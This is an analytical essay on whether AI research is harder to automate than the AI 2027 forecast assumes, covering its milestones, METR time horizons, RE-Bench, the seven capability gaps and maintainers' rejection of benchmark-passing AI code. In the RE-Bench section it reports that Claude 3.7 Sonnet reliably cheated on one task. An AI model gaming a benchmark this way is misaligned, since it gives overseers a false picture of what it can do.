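# Is AI research harder to automate than AI 2027 assumes?

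## What AI 2027 says about automating AI research

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making each new AI system better than the last. Researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind propose changes to how a system learns, engineers write the code to test them, and the successful changes go into the next system. AI systems now write much of that code. If they also did the rest of the work, each generation could help build the next, and progress might speed up sharply. People who study AI disagree about how near that point is and how fast progress would be afterwards.

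*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario published on 3 April by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and by December has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who had published an earlier and fairly successful forecast in 2021. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who wrote the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026,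 Lifland said that he had focused towards the end on two numerical forecasts: how long until AI can take over coding, and how long from there to superintelligence. The team finished both rather late, when moving the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecasts influenced the spacing of the story's milestones, but they mostly explain the team's reasoning, and their numbers do not match the story exactly.

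### The four milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, lists four milestones on the way to superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote them in order for a reporter as SC > SAR > SIAR > ASI (The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025). The last column below gives the supplement's median dates, assuming that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that no one increases training compute after that.

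| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Forecast median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 | Assumed: March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
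| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The story in AI 2027 follows the forecast closely until the last step, which takes about four months less in the story. The forecast's intervals also widen quickly. Even if the superhuman coder arrives on time, they include the possibility that superintelligence takes the rest of the century.

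The definition of the superhuman coder is more demanding than the name suggests. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on the years before the first milestone, require that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must on average finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The 30 refers to the time a task takes, so an agent might think more slowly than that and waste fewer steps. The agents must also cover the specialities of all the company's researchers. For a company with 1,000 research engineers, this means 30,000 agents, each of which gets through the best engineer's eight-hour day in 16 minutes. (*Takeoff Forecast* counts the copies against all human researchers, which makes the workforce somewhat larger.)

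This definition of coding covers implementing experiments but not thinking them up or deciding which to run. The milestone does not require skill at those tasks, though a superhuman coder may have it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first one will already be a superhuman AI researcher or very close to it.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, the superhuman coder is Agent-3. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. The company still keeps its human engineers because they are better at managing teams of agents and judging what is worth trying. Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, is the superhuman AI researcher, and a single copy is better at AI research than any human.

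Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as "vastly better" than a company's best human researcher, meaning that it exceeds the best by twice the gap between the best and the median on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher is worth five median ones, the superintelligent AI researcher has to be worth 25 of the best. Superintelligence has to meet the same standard at every cognitive task, with the gap measured across a whole profession instead of one company's staff.

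The AI Futures Project has since moved to an easier first milestone, the automated coder (AC). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An automated coder has to match only the existing human workforce, whereas a superhuman coder has to match a workforce with 30 copies of everyone, all working 30 times faster.

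### One turn of the research loop

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection, which means thinking up experiments, ranking them and interpreting their results, and experiment implementation, which means coding, running and monitoring them. Much of the argument about automation depends on this split, so it helps to follow a small, invented experiment from start to finish. A team suspects that its training data contains too much easy text, which the model masters early and then learns nothing more from.

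1. *Idea (selection).* A researcher looks at how the model's errors fall during training and proposes to drop the easiest tenth of the text.
2. *Priority (selection).* The team has enough computing time this week for one small run, and it has three ideas. Somebody has to judge which is most likely to help a full-sized model.
3. *Code (implementation).* An engineer writes the filter, connects it to the training program, tests it, and fixes a bug that made it delete short documents of every kind.
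4. *Run (implementation).* Overnight the team trains two small models, one on the filtered text and one on all of it, and watches for crashes.
5. *Interpret (selection).* The filtered model does slightly better on prose and slightly worse on arithmetic. The team has to decide whether the difference is noise, whether it would survive in a much larger model, and what to try next. The answer supplies the idea for the next turn.

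A superhuman coder takes over steps 3 and 4, but it cannot shorten the overnight run on the chips. People still do most of the other steps. In what Kokotajlo and Lifland call the mainline case, elite human scientists direct large teams of agents that carry out their research plans.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research as fractal, with large loops made up of smaller ones, down to a programmer who drafts a feature, runs it and fixes it. In a typical month, as they describe it, the company uses most of its chips for one very large training run. Teams share the rest, and each does a small run every week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work at small scale get a larger test, and a few of them end up in the big run.

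AI 2027 gives two reasons for expecting AI to automate implementation before selection. There is a great deal of human code to learn from, and code is easier to check than a choice of experiment, which makes it easier to generate more training data artificially. In the example, a test exposes the bug in step 3 within minutes. Whether the team chose the right idea in step 2 may not become clear for months, or at all if it never tries the other two ideas. The skill used in steps 1, 2 and 5 is called research taste. AI 2027 measures it by how much progress a researcher gets out of a given amount of experiments.

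### Time horizon and uplift

Two measures recur throughout the debate: how long a task an AI can handle, and how much faster people work with its help.

The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has an AI attempt them and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. Success is near 100% on tasks that take a person seconds and falls towards zero as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%; the 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, Lifland and Jurkovic used an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that the model succeeded, on average, at four in five tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, regardless of how long the model itself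 took.

Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP and a METR employee when he recorded the interview, pointed out that the timings come from people who succeeded. A job that only one person in 10,000 can do counts as a one-hour task if that person does it in an hour. Filan also gave 14 hours as METR's latest 50% time horizon, and said that the best models were close to exhausting its set of tasks.

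In April 2025, the AI Futures Project cited METR's finding that AI's time horizon, the length of software tasks it can complete, had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. The project reasoned that if the trend kept accelerating, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. Its April 2025 forecast model builds on that trend.

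Uplift is how many times faster work goes with AI than without it. With an uplift of 2, a week of work with AI produces as much as two weeks without it. Coding uplift covers only writing software. *AI 2027* mostly uses a wider measure, the "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is the uplift in algorithmic progress, meaning finding ways to get better AI from the same computing power. In the scenario, this multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 when the superhuman coder arrives in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

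AI 2027's multiplier includes the time that experiments take to run, so a company whose coding became instantaneous could still have a low one. It covers only algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so the tenfold multiplier of June 2027 makes AI progress as a whole only about five times faster. The multiplier also compares progress with AI to what people alone would achieve from the same starting point, and doesn't measure how much is left to discover. AI 2027 gives the example of a multiplier of 100 applied to the falling cost of training a model like GPT-4. If that cost had been halving every year, it would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the improvements ran out.

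The dates after March 2027 come from combining uplift with a second estimate, called human-only time. This is how long Kokotajlo and Lifland think the company's people would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or additional chips. From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, they guess a 15% chance of no time and otherwise a median of four years. With a steady uplift multiplier of 5, four years would shrink to less than ten months. In their simulation, the multiplier rises gradually from 5 towards 25 as the AI improves, and the median time is 0.3 years, a little under four months. Both inputs are largely judgement. Lifland told AXRP that the hardest part of the method was knowing how to ask anyone about human-only years.

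### How firmly the authors held to 2027

The title makes the forecast look more confident than it was. Alongside the scenario, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published their all-things-considered medians for the arrival of the superhuman coder, which were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a median of 2033. The 80% intervals were very wide, and Lifland's ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence at the time as 2028. The project now defines artificial general intelligence as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

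The year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. A forecaster can think one year likelier than any other and still put more than half of the probability on later years, if the later possibilities stretch over decades. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that they kept the earlier year partly because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that things would go at least that fast. The team's medians have since moved in both directions.

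A late superhuman coder would not by itself show that AI 2027 is wrong about AI research. The main objection to the scenario concerns the steps between its milestones, so it would apply whatever the starting year. Critics argue that benchmark scores and coding speed make these steps look shorter and more certain than they are, for six reasons. First, benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic tests, while real projects often start from a vague request and produce code that someone has to maintain. Second, success on half, or even four-fifths, of long tasks may be far too little for an agent that works through many steps unsupervised. Third, developers who feel much faster with AI may turn out to have gained little when their work is timed. Fourth, very fast coding may speed up research only modestly, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose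 them. Fifth, AI may improve far more slowly at choosing experiments than at coding them. Sixth, AI learned to code partly from tests that give a result within minutes, and much of research has no such test.

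## How the forecast gets from benchmark tasks to a superhuman coder

The later dates in AI 2027 all depend on a superhuman coder arriving around March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated its arrival in two ways. Lifland put more weight on "benchmarks and gaps", which starts from RE-Bench, a set of research coding tasks at which AI was improving quickly. The forecasters first estimated when AI would roughly match the best people at these tasks. They then listed what such an AI would still be unable to do in a real company, and estimated how long each missing ability would take to develop. The other method extends METR's trend in time horizons until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

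### RE-Bench and the 1.5 mark

METR built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) to measure how far AI can automate AI R&D. It has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster or fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, to answer questions. Each problem comes with starting code, which the person or AI tries to improve as much as possible in the time allowed. METR rescales the results so that 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is the level set by human experts. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 the best AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 with best-of-K, in which the agent makes several attempts and only the highest-scoring one counts.

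Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems. They dropped one because an agent could succeed at it by luck, which best-of-K would reward, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. They count RE-Bench as saturated when an AI averages 1.5 without costing more than a person would. METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores average 1.67, and Lifland and Jurkovic set the threshold a little lower to be sure an AI could reach it. A score of 1.5 would beat about 95% of the human attempts, and they think it is roughly what the best human would average.

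To estimate when scores would reach 1.5, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores so far and got a date in 2026. They suspected that this was slightly too early, since METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch both gave a much wider interval, from September 2025 to the start of 2031.

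RE-Bench scores have since risen roughly on schedule. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by the research group Epoch AI of a survey of 421 people, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 1.13, up from 0.61 a year earlier. The median respondent had predicted 1.1. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo and Larsen, two of AI 2027's authors, did worse on this question relative to other respondents than on any other, because both predicted faster progress. If the score kept rising at its 2025 pace, it would pass 1.5 in autumn 2026.

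The 1.13, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is not strictly comparable with the 1.5 mark, though. Google left out two problems that need internet access, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), but kept the two that Lifland and Jurkovic had dropped, so the two sets have only three problems in common. For most problems, Google also counted the best of 16 two-hour attempts, 32 hours in all, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic's curve allowed 16 hours. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, gives 1.27 for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it gives 1.04 rather than 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, so its figures may come from a different calculation.

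An AI that saturated RE-Bench would still be some way from a superhuman coder. A good solution to one of its tasks changes only about 250 lines of code. Epoch AI notes that the tasks are very clean, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Lifland and Jurkovic also expected such an AI to need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though it might sometimes work for hours with little help.

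### The seven gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic divide the remaining distance into seven gaps. Each gap ends at a milestone that keeps the earlier requirements and adds a new one, so the gaps come in sequence and their lengths add up. They measure each length in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. FutureSearch's column combines the estimates of two of its forecasters.

| Gap | What the AI must newly handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
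|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month, with 80% success, clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Changes of over 20,000 lines in files that total over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | No tests supplied, and only a vague description of what to deliver | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
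| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters had reasonable data for the time horizon and for cost and speed. They say they estimated the other five "much less rigorously".

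The time horizon gap is the easiest to reconstruct. Lifland's ranges have midpoints of about 2.7 hours for the 80% horizon of an AI that has just saturated RE-Bench and about 90 hours for the horizon it needs to reach the milestone. Ninety hours is a little over two working weeks, even though the milestone involves a month-long project. Going from 2.7 to 90 hours takes five doublings. At a median of three months per doubling, that is 15 months, close to the 18 in the simulation, where the doubling time could change along the way.

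### Adding up the gaps

Adding the medians gives the right order of magnitude, but the result is too low because each gap could be a little shorter than its median or much longer. Lifland's 80% interval for feedback loops, for example, runs from 0.8 to 45 months around a median of 6. Suppose there were just two gaps, each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. Their medians add to 6 months, but the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months, with a median of 10. One long gap is enough to make the total long, and with seven gaps, at least one is quite likely to be long. The simulation also assumes that the gaps are correlated, so an AI that struggles with one will probably struggle with the others. This brings the median of the total closer to the sum of the medians without making them equal.

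AI assistance shortens the forecast, because a month of progress at the 2024 rate takes less than a calendar month if AI is speeding up research. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that algorithmic progress will be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 by the time AI saturates RE-Bench, and 8.5 times (Lifland) or 5.5 times (Jurkovic) as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrives. In the simulation, the speedup rises from the lower value to the higher as the AI crosses the gaps. Algorithmic progress is only half of AI progress, so Lifland's 8.5 makes AI progress as a whole about 4.75 times as fast. Using medians alone, his 42.5 months at the 2024 rate become a little under two calendar years.

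So the forecast removes roughly half of the distance by assuming that AI will speed up research before it becomes a superhuman coder. If this earlier AI helps researchers less than Lifland and Jurkovic guess, the forecast date moves later, even if they are right about every gap.

The forecasters also make smaller adjustments. They subtract between a week and six months because companies have better models internally than the public does. They assume that computing power will grow half as fast from 2029 and that the human research workforce will grow more slowly from about 2028, which further delays a superhuman coder if it hasn't arrived by then. The published medians for this method were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

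### Why FutureSearch expected it to take longer

FutureSearch roughly accepted the others' forecast for RE-Bench, and its estimate for the time horizon gap was the shortest of the three. Its later date comes almost entirely from four gaps: engineering complexity, feedback loops, cost and speed, and "other". Dan Schwarz, one of its forecasters, gave the reasons in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* and called feedback loops "our biggest crux".

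AI companies train today's systems with feedback from human raters, from models that imitate human raters, or from automatic tests. FutureSearch doubted that an AI trained this way would cope well without a test. Its forecasters cited METR's RE-Bench paper, in which agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts about 3.4 times. The forecasters attributed much of the agents' success to adjusting the starting settings and checking again, but thought an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would probably match people in this respect. They also expected an AI without tests to need a good memory for what dozens of colleagues want, which is often unstated and keeps changing.

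Lifland based his six-month estimate on three guesses. He first guessed that removing best-of-K and other intermediate feedback would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. Removing that feedback covers only part of the gap to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. He then multiplied by 10% to 50%, because an AI that can finish massive coding projects must have already learned to deal with poor feedback. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months.

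The midpoints of the first two ranges multiply to about 19 months, close to FutureSearch's 18.3. The last step cuts this to about 4, and o3-mini's wider range brings the median back up to 6. So nearly all of the disagreement about feedback loops is about the discount for what AI learns on the way. Schwarz identifies the same source of disagreement when he says that FutureSearch disagrees about how far longer time horizons already include this problem.

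The discount looks too generous to me to take at face value on the forecast's own definitions.

In the milestones for time horizon and engineering complexity, the AI still gets clear instructions and tests, however long the project. An AI could therefore reach both milestones by trying many things and keeping whatever passes, while learning little about how to work without a test. Lifland concedes that AI may keep improving on checkable tasks largely by trial and error. He writes that progress on easily checked benchmarks has repeatedly surprised him, while the real-world effect has been smaller than he would have expected.

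Jurkovic's estimate is harder to defend. He thought best-of-K was worth 4 to 8 months of progress and covered about a third of the problem, which implies 12 to 24 months in total. He expected the earlier gaps to cover half of that, which leaves 6 to 12 months, but his median is 3 months. He also compared how long AI took to reach a given success rate on tasks that METR rates as messier and on cleaner ones. The messier tasks lagged by 15 months when they took under an hour and by 7 months when they were longer. He considered the longer tasks more representative, but their 7-month lag comes close to his median only if it is halved too.

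FutureSearch's reasons do not support 18.3 months either. Schwarz argues that if a software task takes people six months, it is hard to see how anyone could build an AI for it in much less time, since people would need about that long to create the training data or check the results. But many people can check different tasks at once, and AI may not need to train on six-month tasks to do them. Even if the argument holds, it supports a minimum of about six months, which is Lifland's median.

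Later results support FutureSearch's view that this skill does not come automatically with the others. In autumn 2026, leaderboards from Scale Labs showed the best agent solving 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, which consists of long software engineering tasks from public code repositories. On HiL-Bench, which measures whether an agent notices that information is missing and asks a useful question about it, the best score was 80%, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 65%. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the difference can't be converted into months, but agents were still often failing to notice missing information when they had nearly exhausted a benchmark of long tasks.

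On engineering complexity, Lifland treated the larger codebase as equivalent to about four times as much code. That means two doublings at three months each, and he halved the total to three months because nothing else about the tasks gets harder. FutureSearch thought that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase is a different kind of task from a small change. It allowed a lot of time because companies might have to create artificial examples of good changes on that scale. The objection has some force because RE-Bench solutions involve files of about 500 lines in total, a thousandth of the size of the milestone codebase. The extrapolation has to hold over that whole range, and there is no data near the far end. FutureSearch's 11 months is still a guess about how far off the extrapolation might be.

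The dispute over cost and speed is partly about how fast prices fall. Epoch AI found that the price of running AI at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year, while FutureSearch expected a factor closer to 10. A 30-fold fall would take about 10 months at the faster rate and about 18 at the slower one. FutureSearch's figure of 13.5 months lies between the two.

How the cost falls also affects how much faster the agent gets. If an agent learns to finish a task with a thirtieth of the text it used to generate, it becomes 30 times cheaper and about 30 times faster. If the company switches to a cheaper model instead, speed improves much less. In Epoch AI's data, a 300-fold fall in cost came with only about a 3.5-fold gain in speed. Lifland expected the first route to dominate. His main evidence was a comparison of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench, where costs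 fell about tenfold in four months, but he gave this evidence less weight because newer data suggested that the fall was unusually large.

FutureSearch gave 14.7 months to "other" gaps, nearly a fifth of its total. Schwarz's main candidate for such a gap is communication. Even for one well-defined project, a team of agents has to choose an approach, divide the work and fit the pieces back together. Some of this overlaps with the parallel projects gap, which FutureSearch put at only 2 months, so it may have counted part of the difficulty twice. Allowing for surprises is sensible in a forecast like this, but the argument gives little reason to allow almost 15 months instead of Lifland's 5.5.

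FutureSearch had other reasons to expect a later date that none of the model's gaps include. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) expected slow experiments and the need for detailed knowledge of an organisation to hold research back. They doubted that many companies would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use, and also considered government intervention and mishaps at the leading companies. Such considerations moved FutureSearch's median from January 2032 in the model to November 2033 overall.

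FutureSearch has reviewed its forecast twice. Its *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) claimed "(light) evidence" for its slower view, because only Anthropic seemed to be concentrating on speeding up its own research and because other forecasters had moved their dates later. By April 2026 some of those dates had moved earlier again, and FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its own forecast from 2032 to 2031. The author still thought the bottlenecks were real, but asked whether they would "really slow down development that much". Much of the update covers events that resembled the scenario, such as the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. It does not re-estimate the seven gaps, so it is weak evidence about whether 18 months for feedback loops was too long.

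### The time horizon a superhuman coder needs

The time-horizon method extrapolates a trend instead of working through a list of gaps. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumes that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 months. The forecasters estimate how long the horizon on METR's tasks must be for an AI to count as a superhuman coder, leaving aside cost and speed. Lifland's median estimate was 10 years of working time, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two years.

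Despite this, both forecasters got a median of 2027 from the method. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, Jurkovic's requirement is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, those would take 45 and 73 months. But Jurkovic gave a 40% chance, and Lifland a 45% chance, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. On that path, the two requirements take 29 and 37 months. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take 45 months, so the length of the horizon the AI needs makes little difference if the trend accelerates like this. The simulation then shortens both paths further with its assumed speedups from AI.

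Both men required an AI that does the current work of an AI company's programmers as well as all of them combined, but they converted this to METR's scale differently. Lifland first estimated that the AI would need a six-month horizon on real work, compared with the best people working under strong incentives. He then multiplied this by 20, mainly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties that real projects have. The people who set METR's times were also less skilled than a company's best engineers and knew the code less well. When METR had such people resolve issues in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who knew it. A task that METR counts as taking several hours might therefore take a company's own engineer less than an hour.

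Jurkovic pointed out that people fail METR's tasks too. Scored the same way as an AI, they have a horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI's time horizon depends on how often it succeeds, not on whether it succeeds more often than people, so an AI might be better than people at many coding tasks even if its horizon is far shorter than the projects they complete at work. Jurkovic thought an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI R&D with a little help from human colleagues.

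Both corrections are reasonable, and they change the estimate in opposite directions. Lifland's answer is 80 times Jurkovic's, or more than six doublings, so an AI could meet Jurkovic's requirement and still be more than two years short of Lifland's at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. Measuring horizons more precisely would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what METR's tasks leave out. Lifland guessed that the most important omission is poor feedback.

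## Vague instructions and code that must be maintained

METR's tasks give good feedback because a benchmark can hardly work without it. Developers want to score every new model quickly, so they usually need a program to do the scoring, and a program can score only what somebody has defined in advance. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that automatic scoring limits AI benchmarks in general to tasks that are "clean" and close-ended.

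The objection to AI 2027 is that an AI could do well on every task a program can grade and still handle vague requests badly, or write code that colleagues struggle to maintain. In that case, forecasters would learn much less from rising benchmark scores about when a superhuman coder will arrive.

### The same request on a benchmark and in a laboratory

Suppose the job is to make training 10% cheaper.

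On a benchmark, the AI gets a folder with a training program for a small language model and a page of instructions. The program takes 60 minutes on one chip to bring the model's error on some test text below a stated value. The AI has eight hours to cut this to 54 minutes. It may not edit the file that measures the error, but can run the measurement as often as it likes. Any change that reduces the time counts.

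In a laboratory, the head of a team writes "Can we make training 10% cheaper?" and goes into a meeting. The engineer who takes this on has to find out several things alone:

- Which training does she mean? The big run planned for spring, the hundreds of small experiments and the later stage where the model practises on tasks all use different code.
- Does "cheaper" mean money, chip-hours or days? Older chips that stand idle would save money and take longer.
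- What is the 10% relative to? The last big run crashed twice, so preventing crashes might be enough.
- What may get worse? A change could leave the average error alone and make the model slightly worse at arithmetic. Nobody has written down how much worse is acceptable, and the person who would object works in another team.
- Has somebody tried this already? A colleague may have dropped the same trick a year ago because it failed on large models, and the only record is an old chat thread.
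- Who else depends on the code? The team that runs the model for customers reads the same files.
- When is it good enough? A safe 6% may be worth more than a risky 10%.

An experienced engineer settles some of the ambiguities in a vague instruction by asking one good question, and investigates to resolve the rest. Some are partly about which experiments to run, which the superhuman coder doesn't have to decide. But even if people make those decisions, the engineer still has to work out what somebody wants and write code that the next person can change.

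A superhuman coder would leave people very little time to write better instructions. With 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, an engineer who did nothing but write instructions would have to finish a set every 32 seconds for jobs that would take the best engineer a day, or about every 11 minutes for jobs that would take a month. Most of the agents would be idle unless they could start from something nearly as short as the team leader's message.

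### What a list of tasks leaves out

Steve Newman, a software engineer whose start-up product Writely became Google Docs, thinks that splitting a project into tasks loses part of it. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he writes that an engineer might get more than code out of a subtask, such as a slightly better understanding of the problem, a trick for testing, or a small hint that adds up with 20 others until the engineer rethinks the whole approach. If a company gives the subtask to an agent and then discards the agent's memory, it keeps only the code.

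Newman compares two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Writely in about four months, fixing problems as they came up and keeping the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a system for searching huge volumes of logs, took a growing team ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. Fixing its faults one at a time would have overwhelmed the team, so engineers had to look through a month of incidents and find the single change that would prevent a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months working out what its real advantage was and then years rebuilding its servers around it. Newman says he could not have done this in 2005, and the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way.

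He thinks current AIs lack several skills that such projects depend on. One is context management, which means picking the few relevant details out of a mass of information. Another is continuous learning, through which veterans of a project come to know its particular faults and write code that fits its design without having to think about it. A third is metacognition, which means noticing where the team gets stuck and which of its methods work. A task that takes a few hours and starts from a fresh copy of the code hardly requires any of these skills.

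Some requirements only turn up once people use the software. Newman's *When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts essay on AI 2027, gives the example of Waymo, which parked its idle driverless cars next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco. At night the crowded cars began honking at one another. Nobody had anticipated this, so nobody could have put it in a specification or a test.

Newman concludes that software engineering will not be fully automated until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years. Getting there from a time horizon of two hours takes about 16 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take until around the start of 2035, and at four months, until the early 2030s. METR's figure for the time horizon had reached 14 hours by August 2026, which fits the faster pace and leaves nearly 14 doublings. Lifland's requirement for real work was a six-month project. Newman's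 is 200 times as large, which adds about two and a half years at four months per doubling.

A reader who does research on language models replied that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of software engineering. In this reader's experience, the average project takes three or four months and even a major one rarely takes more than nine, which is close to Lifland's requirement. But Newman also quotes Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and has seen the work become more complicated. Around the launch of ChatGPT, the training that follows a model's first big run had two or three separate stages. Teams now merge and split many intermediate versions, and Lambert spends much of his time predicting what will block the work next.

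Both are accounts of personal experience, and both could be right, since a single experiment may be short while the training system it feeds into is a large project that is never finished. The AI 2027 scenario depends on a superhuman coder that can write code for experiments and for the training system.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Programmers usually add code to a shared project through a pull request, a proposed change that one of the project's maintainers reviews and either merges or sends back. One way to measure what benchmarks miss is to check whether maintainers would merge code that passes a benchmark's tests.

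In its *Research Update* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects as an agent with basic tools. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent could not see the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, about what one would expect from its one-hour time horizon. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that was fit to merge without changes.

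Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, a third of the average time for doing a task from scratch. The sample is small, the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, and METR notes that large, mature projects like these two have very high standards.

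The requests were clear. One task asks for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji, and the description gives the function's name and inputs and links to a related module. METR read all the descriptions and believed that an agent could solve the tasks without private knowledge. The agent mostly fell short on what these projects expect of every change, such as tests and documentation. This is evidence about code that people have to maintain, but it is little evidence about vague requests.

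A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in twelve Python projects. A solution passes the benchmark if it satisfies the tests that came with the original fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests, which covered 95 of the problems. The AI solutions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR also included some of the original human fixes and did not tell the reviewers which pull requests came from people.

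The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them at the time. METR therefore rescaled the merge rates so that 68% counts as 100%, and a model with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%. On this scale, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. They rejected some for bad style and others because the change broke something else or did not fix the reported problem.

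METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to the review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. All four passing submissions in its earlier study had inadequate tests.

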